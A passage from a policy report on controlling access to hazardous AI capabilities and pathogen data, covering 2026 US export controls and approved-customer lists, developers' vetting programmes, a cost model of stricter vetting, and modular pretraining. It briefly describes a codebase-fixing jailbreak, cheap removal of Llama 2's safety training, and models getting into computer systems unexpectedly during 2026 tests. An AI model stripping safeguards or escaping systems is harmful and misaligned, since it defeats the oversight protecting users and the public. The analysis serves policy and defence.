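The proposal assumes that a model's abilities depend closely on its training data, and there is some evidence for this. ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data, and the genome model Evo 2 had similar weaknesses after its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, its predictions about them improved. Omitting data therefore gives limited protection if other people can obtain it and add it back.

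The levels would apply only to new data, because governments cannot recall virus sequences already made public. Bloomfield and colleagues are most concerned about functional data, which link a virus's genetic sequence to its behaviour and are expensive to produce. They think a model needs such data to learn the most worrying abilities, but they acknowledge that several models predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If general models can learn those abilities from public sequences, restricting new functional data will achieve much less.

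At the two highest levels, scientists would run their code in a secure research environment. The data would stay there, and a reviewer would check the results before they are released. OpenSAFELY in England already uses this method for health records. For biological data, the environment could also prevent scientists from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. The data owner would have much more control than under the IBBIS agreement, which gives approved users the data. However, the environment would need powerful computers, and the existing examples do not include large-scale AI training.

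Some of the proposed safeguards are not ready. At BDL-3, Bloomfield and colleagues include confidential computing, which is meant to hide data even from the people who administer the computers. But they write that reliably hiding sensitive data throughout a research project is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. Simpler measures, such as flagging a scientist who downloads an unusual amount of data a week before leaving a job, could be introduced sooner but would produce false alarms.

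Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before starting an experiment, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private companies as well as laboratories with government grants.

These guarantees respond to problems with access to human genetic data at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH committees can take months to decide, and scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals that are difficult or impossible to appeal. The proposed deadlines and appeals would especially help applicants from unfamiliar institutions, who are more likely to face doubts. They would also need funding, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for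 a secure platform that small laboratories could use.

An outbreak would be the hardest test of data access controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same University of Virginia academic, considers how the levels might have worked in the early days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. Someone would still have to recognise the outbreak and authorise the exception, and the facts are least clear in the first few days, when a sequence is most valuable to vaccine makers. An automatic exemption for the first sequences from an unexplained cluster of cases would be safer for public health, though those sequences could never be withdrawn.

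How broad the controls should be is also unsettled. Jaime Yassif of NTI supports tiered access but asks whether restricting data about human pathogens would be enough, or whether the restrictions would have to cover more of biology. Wider controls would mean vetting a larger number of honest scientists. National rules would also be easy to avoid if another country published similar data, so Bloomfield and colleagues say every country with major biological laboratories would eventually have to adopt comparable rules.

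## Customer approval by the United States government in 2026

Until June 2026, American developers largely decided for themselves which customers could use their strongest models. The federal government then began to take part in these decisions through two legal instruments. One is a voluntary framework under which developers consult officials before releasing a model. The other is export controls, which let the government order a developer to keep foreign nationals from using a model.

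### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials.

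A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The stated aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't limit how long the trusted partners may have the model before everyone else.

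Under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models.

### The export-control order of 12 June

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. Its other models stayed available, presumably including Mythos Preview for Glasswing's foreign members.

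According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) for Fable 5, but Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of it. The technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. OpenAI uses a very similar request to illustrate why attackers and defenders are hard to tell apart. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

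The government's concern was broader than this one technique. In the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026).

### Approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5

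On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of customers. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers, which OpenAI had not named. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed this at the government's request. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

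Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let it return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had more safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared most about who the users were, because Mythos went to known organisations and Fable went to the public. It also means that officials did not trust Fable's safeguards to substitute for vetting users.

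The government then lifted the controls on both models, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. According to an essay in Tech Policy Press, Anthropic's models were shut down for nineteen days and access to GPT-5.6 was restricted for two weeks. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

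When officials approved the first GPT-5.6 customers, the framework for these decisions did not exist yet, and agencies still had more than a month to write it.

In mid-July, the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the June order had called for, through which government and companies find and fix software flaws. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

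CNBC also said the administration's moves left the future of Daybreak and Project Glasswing in doubt. The companies running both programs continued to take and decide applications themselves, though Anthropic involves the government in reviews for its highest tier.

### The framework of August

A White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On 4 August, officials met leading AI companies to discuss it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting and did not disclose how it would evaluate models.

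The White House plan to vet AI models would exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption is convenient for small developers, but checks before release matter most for open models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Even without the exemption, a voluntary American framework would have little influence over Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open-weight models.

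More than a month later, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A start-up that wants to build a strong model therefore can't find out what the government will ask of it, although its largest competitors already know. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

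The test should stay secret for much the same reasons as SecureBio's closed tests. Attackers could use it as a guide, and developers could tailor their models to it. Neither reason applies to the rules for choosing customers or to the agencies' deadlines and duties.

### What each instrument lets the government decide

The two instruments differ in how much they compel and in what they ask about a customer.

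| | Voluntary framework | Export control |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Executive Order 14409 | Probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Who decides | NSA director on the model; officials and the developer on the partners | Commerce Department |
| What matters about a customer | Whether it is a suitable early user | Whether the user is a foreign national |
| When it applies | Before general release | At any time, including after release |
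| If the developer refuses | The order provides no penalty | The developer breaks the law |

The legal basis of the 12 June directive has to be inferred, because the government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the 2018 act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has often sent such "is informed" letters to makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, usually about named customers in China that might be involved in weapons programmes. It had never before used one to keep a product from all foreigners.

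It is also disputed whether the act covers this kind of product. Anthropic's customers send questions to its servers and receive answers, so the model never leaves the company. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the argument of the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. He considers the export regulations a plausible basis for the directive but notes that remote access to a model may not count as an "export". Anthropic complied instead of contesting the point, and the government lifted the controls before any court had to decide.

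Export control is a blunt way to vet customers because it specifies whom a developer must exclude but provides no test for everyone else. Under the directive's terms, an American with a criminal record for hacking could have kept using Fable 5. The framework in principle lets officials consider what an organisation does and how well it would protect a model, but it also gives them far more discretion.

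### The trusted partner list

The trusted partner list lacks most of the vetting steps that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their own programmes. The government does not appear to have published an application form, a list of required documents, a decision deadline or an appeals procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds no established criteria for becoming a partner, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible.

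The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership of the list may be among "the hottest tickets in corporate America". A bank on the list can use a new model to look for flaws in its systems before criminals can buy that model. It also gains an advantage unrelated to security, because it can start building products on the model weeks before a rival.

Under the order, developers and the government choose partners together, but it is unclear who compiles the list. The administration approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which suggests that OpenAI proposed the names. CNBC's source expected future releases to need explicit approval for every partner. If the government can only veto names, a company needs the developer to propose it first, which gives an advantage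 to the large customers that developers already know. A company could try to lobby for a place if the government can also add names.

Several offices have had a role. The NSA designates the models. The Commerce Department issued the directive to Anthropic, and Lutnick discussed the GPT-5.6 release with Altman two days before the announcement. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has asked developers to withhold models from a foreign tester. A company left off the list would have trouble finding out which office had turned it down, or whether any had considered it.

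The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so an excluded company would need to base a claim on another law. American executive orders commonly include this clause.

Small operators of critical infrastructure could lose the most. In the order, the president also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to advanced models where appropriate. It is not known whether any such institutions were among OpenAI's first 20 or so customers. A small hospital can find out from Anthropic's programme what to submit, but it is unlikely to have a lobbyist who could find out what the White House wants.

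The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what a partner does. It also objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. Federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, could review the assessments, while government agencies kept the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more useful for finding technical errors than for resisting political pressure.

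### Screening by nationality

Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality to obey the June directive while still serving Americans. Rozenshtein argues that it could not verify nationality at scale, so the order led to a shutdown for all users, although it was only about foreigners. The identity checks in Anthropic's own programmes would not have solved the problem, because they accept a driving licence, which does not usually show nationality, and most customers had never gone through a check.

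Business customers have a harder task, because one account can serve thousands of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, explains that the rules on "deemed exports" can apply when a foreign employee or contractor uses a controlled model inside the United States. They may also apply when nobody logs in to the model directly. For example, an American software company might build Fable into a tool that checks its programmers' code. If an engineer in its Warsaw office submits a file and the tool forwards it to Fable, the company may have unintentionally exported a controlled service.

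Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every system that could call a restricted model, identify which foreign staff can use the model, and keep records of when they cut off access. A large bank can do this, but a university laboratory with students from a dozen countries would probably find it easier to stop using the model, or might be tempted to divide its work by citizenship.

Nationality is also poor evidence of intent. Almost no foreign users have any connection to Russian or Chinese military intelligence, and an intelligence service can recruit an American or steal an American's password. A nationality rule is simple to state and makes it harder for a hostile service to open an account in the ordinary way, but it excludes far more honest people than the checks on purpose and account security in the developers' programmes.

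Foreign companies have to plan for another such order. Anthropic has agreed to supply Claude to 50,000 employees of the Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services in 56 countries, and a directive like the one in June would immediately bar nearly all of them from the affected models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* examines the consequences for access abroad and for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to rely on AI it controls. Reddy writes that Washington used the voluntary system to shape the release of two powerful models, which is accurate for GPT-5.6, but the June directive to Anthropic was mandatory. The difference matters to foreign customers because a developer can negotiate over a request but must comply with an export control at once.

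Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by a political risk firm, warns that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell their models abroad. The warning gained some support on 17 July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called this "concerning" and argued that other countries would not follow American rules. None of this shows that the restrictions caused any customer to switch, and Moonshot must have begun work on the model long before June.

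### Foreign testers

In September, the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and described this as the policy for every new frontier model.

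The policy had changed markedly since the spring. Anthropic says the institute helped it test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. By late September, Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and was offering the model only to a set of American organisations. It said it was working with the government to admit more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

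A short delay may do little harm if the British testers still get the model before the public does, but after release they can no longer persuade the developer to fix a fault before the public has the model. The institute is one of the few expert evaluators that depend on neither developers' money nor the American government, so an American agency could not replace it.

### The security case and its critics

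The government had reason to worry about these models, because Anthropic had warned in April that Mythos was very good at finding flaws that attackers could exploit. A short period of restricted access lets defenders fix such flaws first, which is why Anthropic started Glasswing. The government can add intelligence about foreign attackers that no developer has, and it can compare models from competing companies that do not share their secrets. The Tech Policy Press essay criticises the secrecy but accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle.

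The case for the 12 June directive in particular looks weak on the public evidence. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. O'Brien reports that Stamos found no risk that other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, don't also pose. Stamos is now an executive at an AI security company, and Anthropic has a commercial interest, but their accounts agree. The government may have had classified evidence that neither of them saw, but it hasn't published any.

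Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. It also argues that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so if the government made every developer withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

Critics of the approvals on 26 June worried more about favouritism. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that political appointees were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reports. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying that officials had played down the risks and had not hired experts to deal with them.

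### Is this a licensing system?

Two think tanks with different politics argue that the government has created a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says the June order was really setting up involuntary approval of new models and that events have proved this. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no developer can treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) makes a similar case, but it is not independent support because Conner also wrote the Center's article.

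American developers do not need a licence under the order, in the strict sense of a permission without which a release is illegal. An essay in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have required one without a supporting statute. But the Commerce Department already has statutory authority to control exports. It can threaten to use that authority against a developer that ignores a voluntary request, or rely on the developer remembering what happened in June.

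OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence for this view. It gave up a planned public launch at the government's request and waited about two weeks, even though it said GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The Center also says the administration is punishing companies that do not comply. The evidence for this is weaker, because Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable before the launch and the stated reason for the directive was a security concern. But Anthropic was fighting the government in court at the time, after the Pentagon had designated it a security risk, so some observers suspect retaliation. Outsiders cannot confirm or rule this out without knowing the government's reasons.

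The Center also describes a hypothetical case in which the government secretly adds the Republican National Committee to the list before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that this has happened. Such a choice would be hard to justify given the order's emphasis on critical infrastructure, but nobody would have to justify it if the list were unpublished.

A proper licensing law could be better for customers and developers than the present arrangement, since it would normally provide written criteria, reasons for refusal and a way to appeal. The Center wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional veto.

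### The position in late 2026

The administration's most visible work in the autumn was on how companies supervise themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether these steps will later become law.

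On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then.

These controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, as several did during tests in 2026. None of the announced deadlines concerns the choice of customers. If a company includes its vetting rules in the audit, an auditor could check whether the company follows them, but would have no authority over the government's list.

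## What the cases share, where they differ, and what stricter vetting costs

In most of the seven cases, the gatekeeper judges applicants by their identity, employer and past work, because it cannot observe their intentions. None of the gatekeepers appears to have published how often it turns away honest applicants or lets in dangerous ones.

| Case | What lies behind the gate | Who decides | Evidence | What approval changes | Later monitoring | Public criteria and appeals |
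|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's tests | Biology questions, answers and scoring guides | SecureBio | For the virology test, a record in biosecurity or AI safety | The customer can run the test itself | Holdout questions, canary strings | Brief criteria, no published appeal |
| Outside testers of GPT-5.5 | An unreleased model | OpenAI | None published | Early use with the biology filter off | Requests pass through OpenAI's servers | Neither |
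| OpenAI's Daybreak | Help with sensitive security work | OpenAI | ID and a hardware key, or business checks | Fewer refusals, plus specialised models in Red | Stored requests, unless exempt | Factors listed, but support staff cannot reverse a refusal |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Help with sensitive security work | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | ID or business checks, plus proof of offensive work in higher tiers | Looser cybersecurity safeguards | Stored requests and human review, unless exempt | Detailed criteria, new application after seven days |
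| OpenAI's biology access | Detailed answers on dual-use biology | OpenAI | Affiliation, research purpose, controls on insiders | Fuller answers, or a specialised biology model | The institution supervises and reports misuse within 24 hours | Requirements listed, no published appeal |
| Biological design tools (NTI's proposal) | Riskier tools | Each developer or host | From an email address to project documents | Hosted use or a copy | Only on hosted versions | The proposal asks for transparent criteria |
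| US trusted partners | Models before general release | Officials and developers | None published | Earlier use | Not public | Neither |

### What happens after a mistaken approval

The most important difference is whether the gatekeeper keeps the model or evaluation on its own servers or hands over a copy. If OpenAI approves a Daybreak customer by mistake, it can cut off that customer's access later. SecureBio cannot retrieve questions and answers it has already given to a careless licensee.

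The strictest checks should therefore apply to copies. The published rules seem closer to the reverse. The terms for SecureBio's virology test mainly require a record of relevant work, while individuals need a government ID and a hardware key to use Daybreak. A reasonable explanation is that a model that writes working exploits can do more damage than a virology test. SecureBio may also check more than it publishes. Carter and Butchello's framework for biological tools does apply stricter checks to copies.

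The schemes also differ in how much protection remains if the wrong person gets in. Anthropic's lowest cybersecurity tier still blocks much offensive work, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber completes nearly all such requests, so a vetting mistake matters far more with the OpenAI model. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of its biology model built on GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and describes trusted access and responsible deployment as the primary safeguard.

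A refused applicant has a fair chance of learning why from some gatekeepers and no chance from others. Anthropic lists acceptable evidence for each tier, so a small testing firm can see which document it lacks. OpenAI names the factors it considers but does not explain individual results. The federal government has not published even its general rules. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement in September that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

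Unpublished rules can also change without warning. By 11 October the White House had dropped its September request to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### An invented example

In an invented example, 10,000 people apply to a programme and 20 of them are malicious. The provider can use a looser vetting process, which admits 90% of honest applicants and stops 80% of malicious ones, or a stricter one, which admits 60% and stops 95%.

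| | Looser gate | Stricter gate | Effect of tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants refused | 998 | 3,992 | 2,994 more |
| Attackers stopped | 16 | 19 | 3 more |
| Honest refusals per attacker stopped | 62 | 210 | 998 |

The stricter gate refuses an average of 210 honest users for each attacker it stops, but this average understates how many more are refused for each extra attacker stopped. The looser gate would already stop 16 attackers, so the provider has to weigh 2,994 additional refusals against stopping only three more attackers, or 998 refusals for each.

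Let H be the average harm that an admitted attacker causes and B the average benefit to an honest user. Stricter vetting prevents harm worth 3H but deprives honest users of benefits worth 2,994B, so it is worthwhile only if H is more than 998 times B. If access is worth $1,000 to the average honest user, the average admitted attacker would have to cause almost $1 million of damage. A successful attack on a hospital could easily cost more than that, but many attackers would achieve nothing, which lowers the average.

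The threshold depends heavily on how many applicants are malicious. With 200 attackers among the 10,000, the stricter gate would refuse 98 more honest people for each additional attacker it stopped. A provider that doesn't know whether it faces 20 attackers or 200 therefore cannot estimate this ratio even to within a factor of ten.

The threshold also depends on whether refused applicants can get an equally capable model elsewhere. If half of the attackers could, refusing attackers would prevent only half as much harm, and the threshold would double to 1,996. If half of the honest applicants could too, refusing them would also do half as much harm, and the threshold would return to 998. Monitoring that catches half of the admitted attackers before they do any damage would again double the threshold, because a strict gate would have half as much harm left to prevent.

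Averages may mislead here. The three additional attackers got past the looser vetting, so they are probably more competent than the 16 it stopped and could do more harm, which favours stricter vetting. The benefits to honest users also vary, since most would save some time but one might find a flaw in software that millions of people use.

Letting people reapply could considerably reduce the number of honest applicants refused for each attacker stopped. If everyone could apply up to three times and each decision were independent, the stricter gate would eventually admit about 94% of honest applicants and 14% of attackers. Compared with the looser gate under the same rule, it would refuse about 91 more honest people per additional attacker stopped, instead of 998 with a single attempt. But real decisions are not independent. An honest applicant who lacks a required certificate this week will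 probably lack it next week, while an attacker may learn from a refusal which forged document to improve.

### Which of these quantities anyone has measured

Nobody appears to have published what share of applicants to any of these programmes are malicious, or what share of those the vetting stops. When OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity programme in April, it said roughly how many it would admit but not how many it had refused. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged making or expecting mistakes in verification, but neither has given an error rate.

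A provider could estimate both error rates without waiting for an attack. It could hire testers to apply under invented identities, and have experienced reviewers recheck a random sample of refused applications. The tests would show how well the vetting detects the testers' false identities, though a foreign intelligence service might have more convincing ones. Neither method would show how many real attackers apply.

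Refusal benchmarks such as BioTIER do not fill this gap, because they measure how models respond to requests, not how reviewers treat people. Evidence of the benefit to honest users is partial and consists mostly of counts of software flaws that approved organisations found. The harm that vetting prevents is much harder to measure, because refused attackers rarely disclose what they had planned.

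The best evidence concerns substitutes for restricted models. Researchers can give the same test to a restricted model and to one that anyone can download, as SecureBio and Reflection AI have done in biology. They can learn from this whether a comparable model exists, but not how many refused applicants would find and manage to use it.

### Giving defenders a head start

Supporters of screened access in cybersecurity often argue for differential access, which means shaping who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. A developer might promote a low-risk tool as widely as possible, offer a riskier one only to vetted users, or limit the most dangerous one to a few selected defenders. In each case the developer tries to help defenders adopt the tool, a more ambitious goal than keeping criminals out.

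The argument's premise is that attackers will eventually get similar models. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the update, a better model does not help an attacker exploit that flaw. Early access is therefore most valuable to organisations whose software many others use. In its plans for Project Glasswing, Anthropic prioritised additional providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers.

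Many water utilities and small hospitals would gain little from a head start, because they have no one who could operate a model that finds flaws, let alone repair old equipment while it is running. OpenAI wants to reach such organisations through intermediaries. The trade publication TechInformed lists these as managed security firms, industry bodies, security vendors and programmes supported by the US cyberdefence agency, CISA. Using intermediaries leaves OpenAI with fewer organisations to vet but makes each intermediary a more attractive target.

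Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. OpenAI reported in April that Codex Security, its code-scanning product, had helped fix more than 3,000 critical or high-severity flaws. That figure is more useful than a count of discoveries, although OpenAI did not estimate how many of the flaws developers would have fixed anyway. OpenAI also gave free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects.

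Restricting access can also weaken the defenders who are left out. If a rival state develops a comparable model, or someone steals a restricted one, organisations without access will face kinds of attack they have had no chance to practise against. This is a good reason to widen access quickly after the first defenders have repaired the most serious flaws. The argument is weaker in biology, because vaccines take too long for a few months' head start to help much.

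### Open-weight substitutes

If an attacker can download a model almost as good as the restricted one, strict vetting mainly inconveniences honest people. Removing the downloaded model's trained refusals may cost very little. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. They also point out that a safety test of the original model is weak evidence of how safe the altered versions that others make from it are.

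American policy does little about this. The federal framework doesn't cover open models, and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

Defenders of vetting can reply that the substitutes are usually somewhat worse. SecureBio's estimate of a four-month lag between closed and open-weight models suggests that restricting access to the newest model still delays misuse, and in cybersecurity a few months is enough to fix many flaws. A large open-weight model also needs expensive computers and someone who can set it up. This argument is stronger for amateurs than for a well-funded criminal group.

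Honest applicants who are refused can also switch to another model, so refusing them does less harm. But switching may be harder for them than for attackers. A bank's own rules might forbid it to run a Chinese model, and an academic may lack the computers, while a criminal can ignore licence terms and rent machines with stolen money. If so, strict vetting for an easily replaced model puts defenders at a disadvantage.

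It is sensible to loosen access restrictions as substitutes improve. OpenAI's tiers already work somewhat like this, because users in the lower Daybreak tier get fewer refusals from several older models but not from the newest ones. However, OpenAI has not committed to loosening access when open-weight models reach a particular capability level.

Toh and Jain would instead stop developers from releasing the weights of the most capable models. They accept that open weights let people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and audit them independently, and would keep these benefits for less capable systems. Their proposal would let developers keep control of their models after release. But it needs agreement among countries with strong AI developers, and one country that refused could supply everyone else.

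### Developers as kingmakers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, published in June 2026, raises a different objection. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also need access to the best models, and Anthropic and OpenAI help decide who gets it. Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also notes a commercial motive, since selective access lets developers earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. A developer can therefore restrict a model for sincere safety reasons and still profit from choosing its customers.

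OpenAI committed in April to decide access by objective criteria, such as identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses them. According to TechInformed, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and giving the strongest cybersecurity models only to a few selected organisations.

Automatic identity checks reduce the scope for favouritism because every applicant has to show a passport, including large customers. They help much less in choosing between applicants who all have passports, and OpenAI also considers the wider benefit to cybersecurity, which is a matter of judgement. Whoever writes the criteria also has power, even if a computer applies them. For example, a requirement to have been in business for a year is objective, but it still protects established firms from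 new competitors.

The two developers' approaches have become more similar in practice, as Anthropic replaced invitations with published requirements and OpenAI added a separate approval for its strongest cybersecurity model. Both still use some discretion in choosing who gets access, though Anthropic's published evidence lists make it easier for outsiders to notice an unexplained exception.

Toh and Jain recommend that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes or an international standards organisation, define access tiers. This would remove the developers' commercial interest from the decision. But public bodies are not always open, as the American government's unpublished partner list shows, and they might take months to respond to a new model. A more modest reform would leave developers in charge of admissions but let an independent reviewer hear appeals and publish refusal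 rates by type of applicant. A rejected start-up could then see whether firms like it were refused unusually often.

### Independent researchers

Stricter vetting most clearly disadvantages researchers without an employer. They can apply only for the lowest cybersecurity tier at OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenAI's biology programmes do not admit them. The restrictions have a practical basis, because an employer can run background checks, discipline staff and pay for damage, and checking one company takes much less work than checking each of its researchers.

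Approving an organisation gives access to more people who might misuse it or lose control of it. An approved company can give up to 75 people access to Anthropic's middle tier, while a freelancer would be the only user of their own account. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview relied on a contractor's employee, so affiliation did not prevent it. A freelancer with ten years of published security research may well be a safer customer than the newest employee of an approved firm. For freelancers, as for scientists at less established institutions, the usual evidence of legitimacy reflects resources as well as trustworthiness.

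Reapplying will not help, because the researcher will be refused for the same reason each time. Developers could instead accept a sponsor, such as a university or an established open-source project, or let the researcher use a stronger model in a supervised environment. Either option would take more work per person than checking a company, so it would suit only the few people whose research needs the strongest models.

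Excluding independent researchers also reduces outside scrutiny of the models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that evaluators' access varies between developers, that companies often decide what evaluators may test, and that nothing requires developers to act on the findings. SecureBio suggests requiring independent biological evaluations of any model that the US government buys or deploys. It also suggests giving developers some protection from liability if they test early and fix the problems they find. This safe harbour would not protect the researchers who test the models, and it could create more work for established evaluators like SecureBio while still excluding individual researchers.

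### Keeping dangerous knowledge in separate modules

All these schemes give unapproved users a model that may still contain the dangerous knowledge, and rely on refusals and filters to withhold that knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic, describes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), an attempt to separate the knowledge during training.

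GRAM adds several small modules to each layer of a language model, one for each sensitive field. Training on ordinary text updates the model's shared parameters, occasionally with a random module switched on so that the shared part learns to work with or without it. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module, but updates the shared parameters only some of the time (for about half of the virology batches in the main experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can leave switched on for an approved virologist and remove for everyone else. With four modules, a single training run allows 16 combinations.

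In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of general material and about 40 million tokens from each of the four specialised fields, such as virology. For comparison, they trained five separate models, one on general text alone and four that each added a single field. GRAM nearly matched all five, both in the capabilities it kept and in those it lost, using a fifth of the training compute.

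The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on about half a million tokens from the removed fields. GRAM resisted this about as well as the models that were never trained on those fields. A conventional unlearning method, which is meant to erase knowledge from a model after training, lost most of its effect. With much more data or computing power, an attacker could probably restore some of the knowledge in any of these models.

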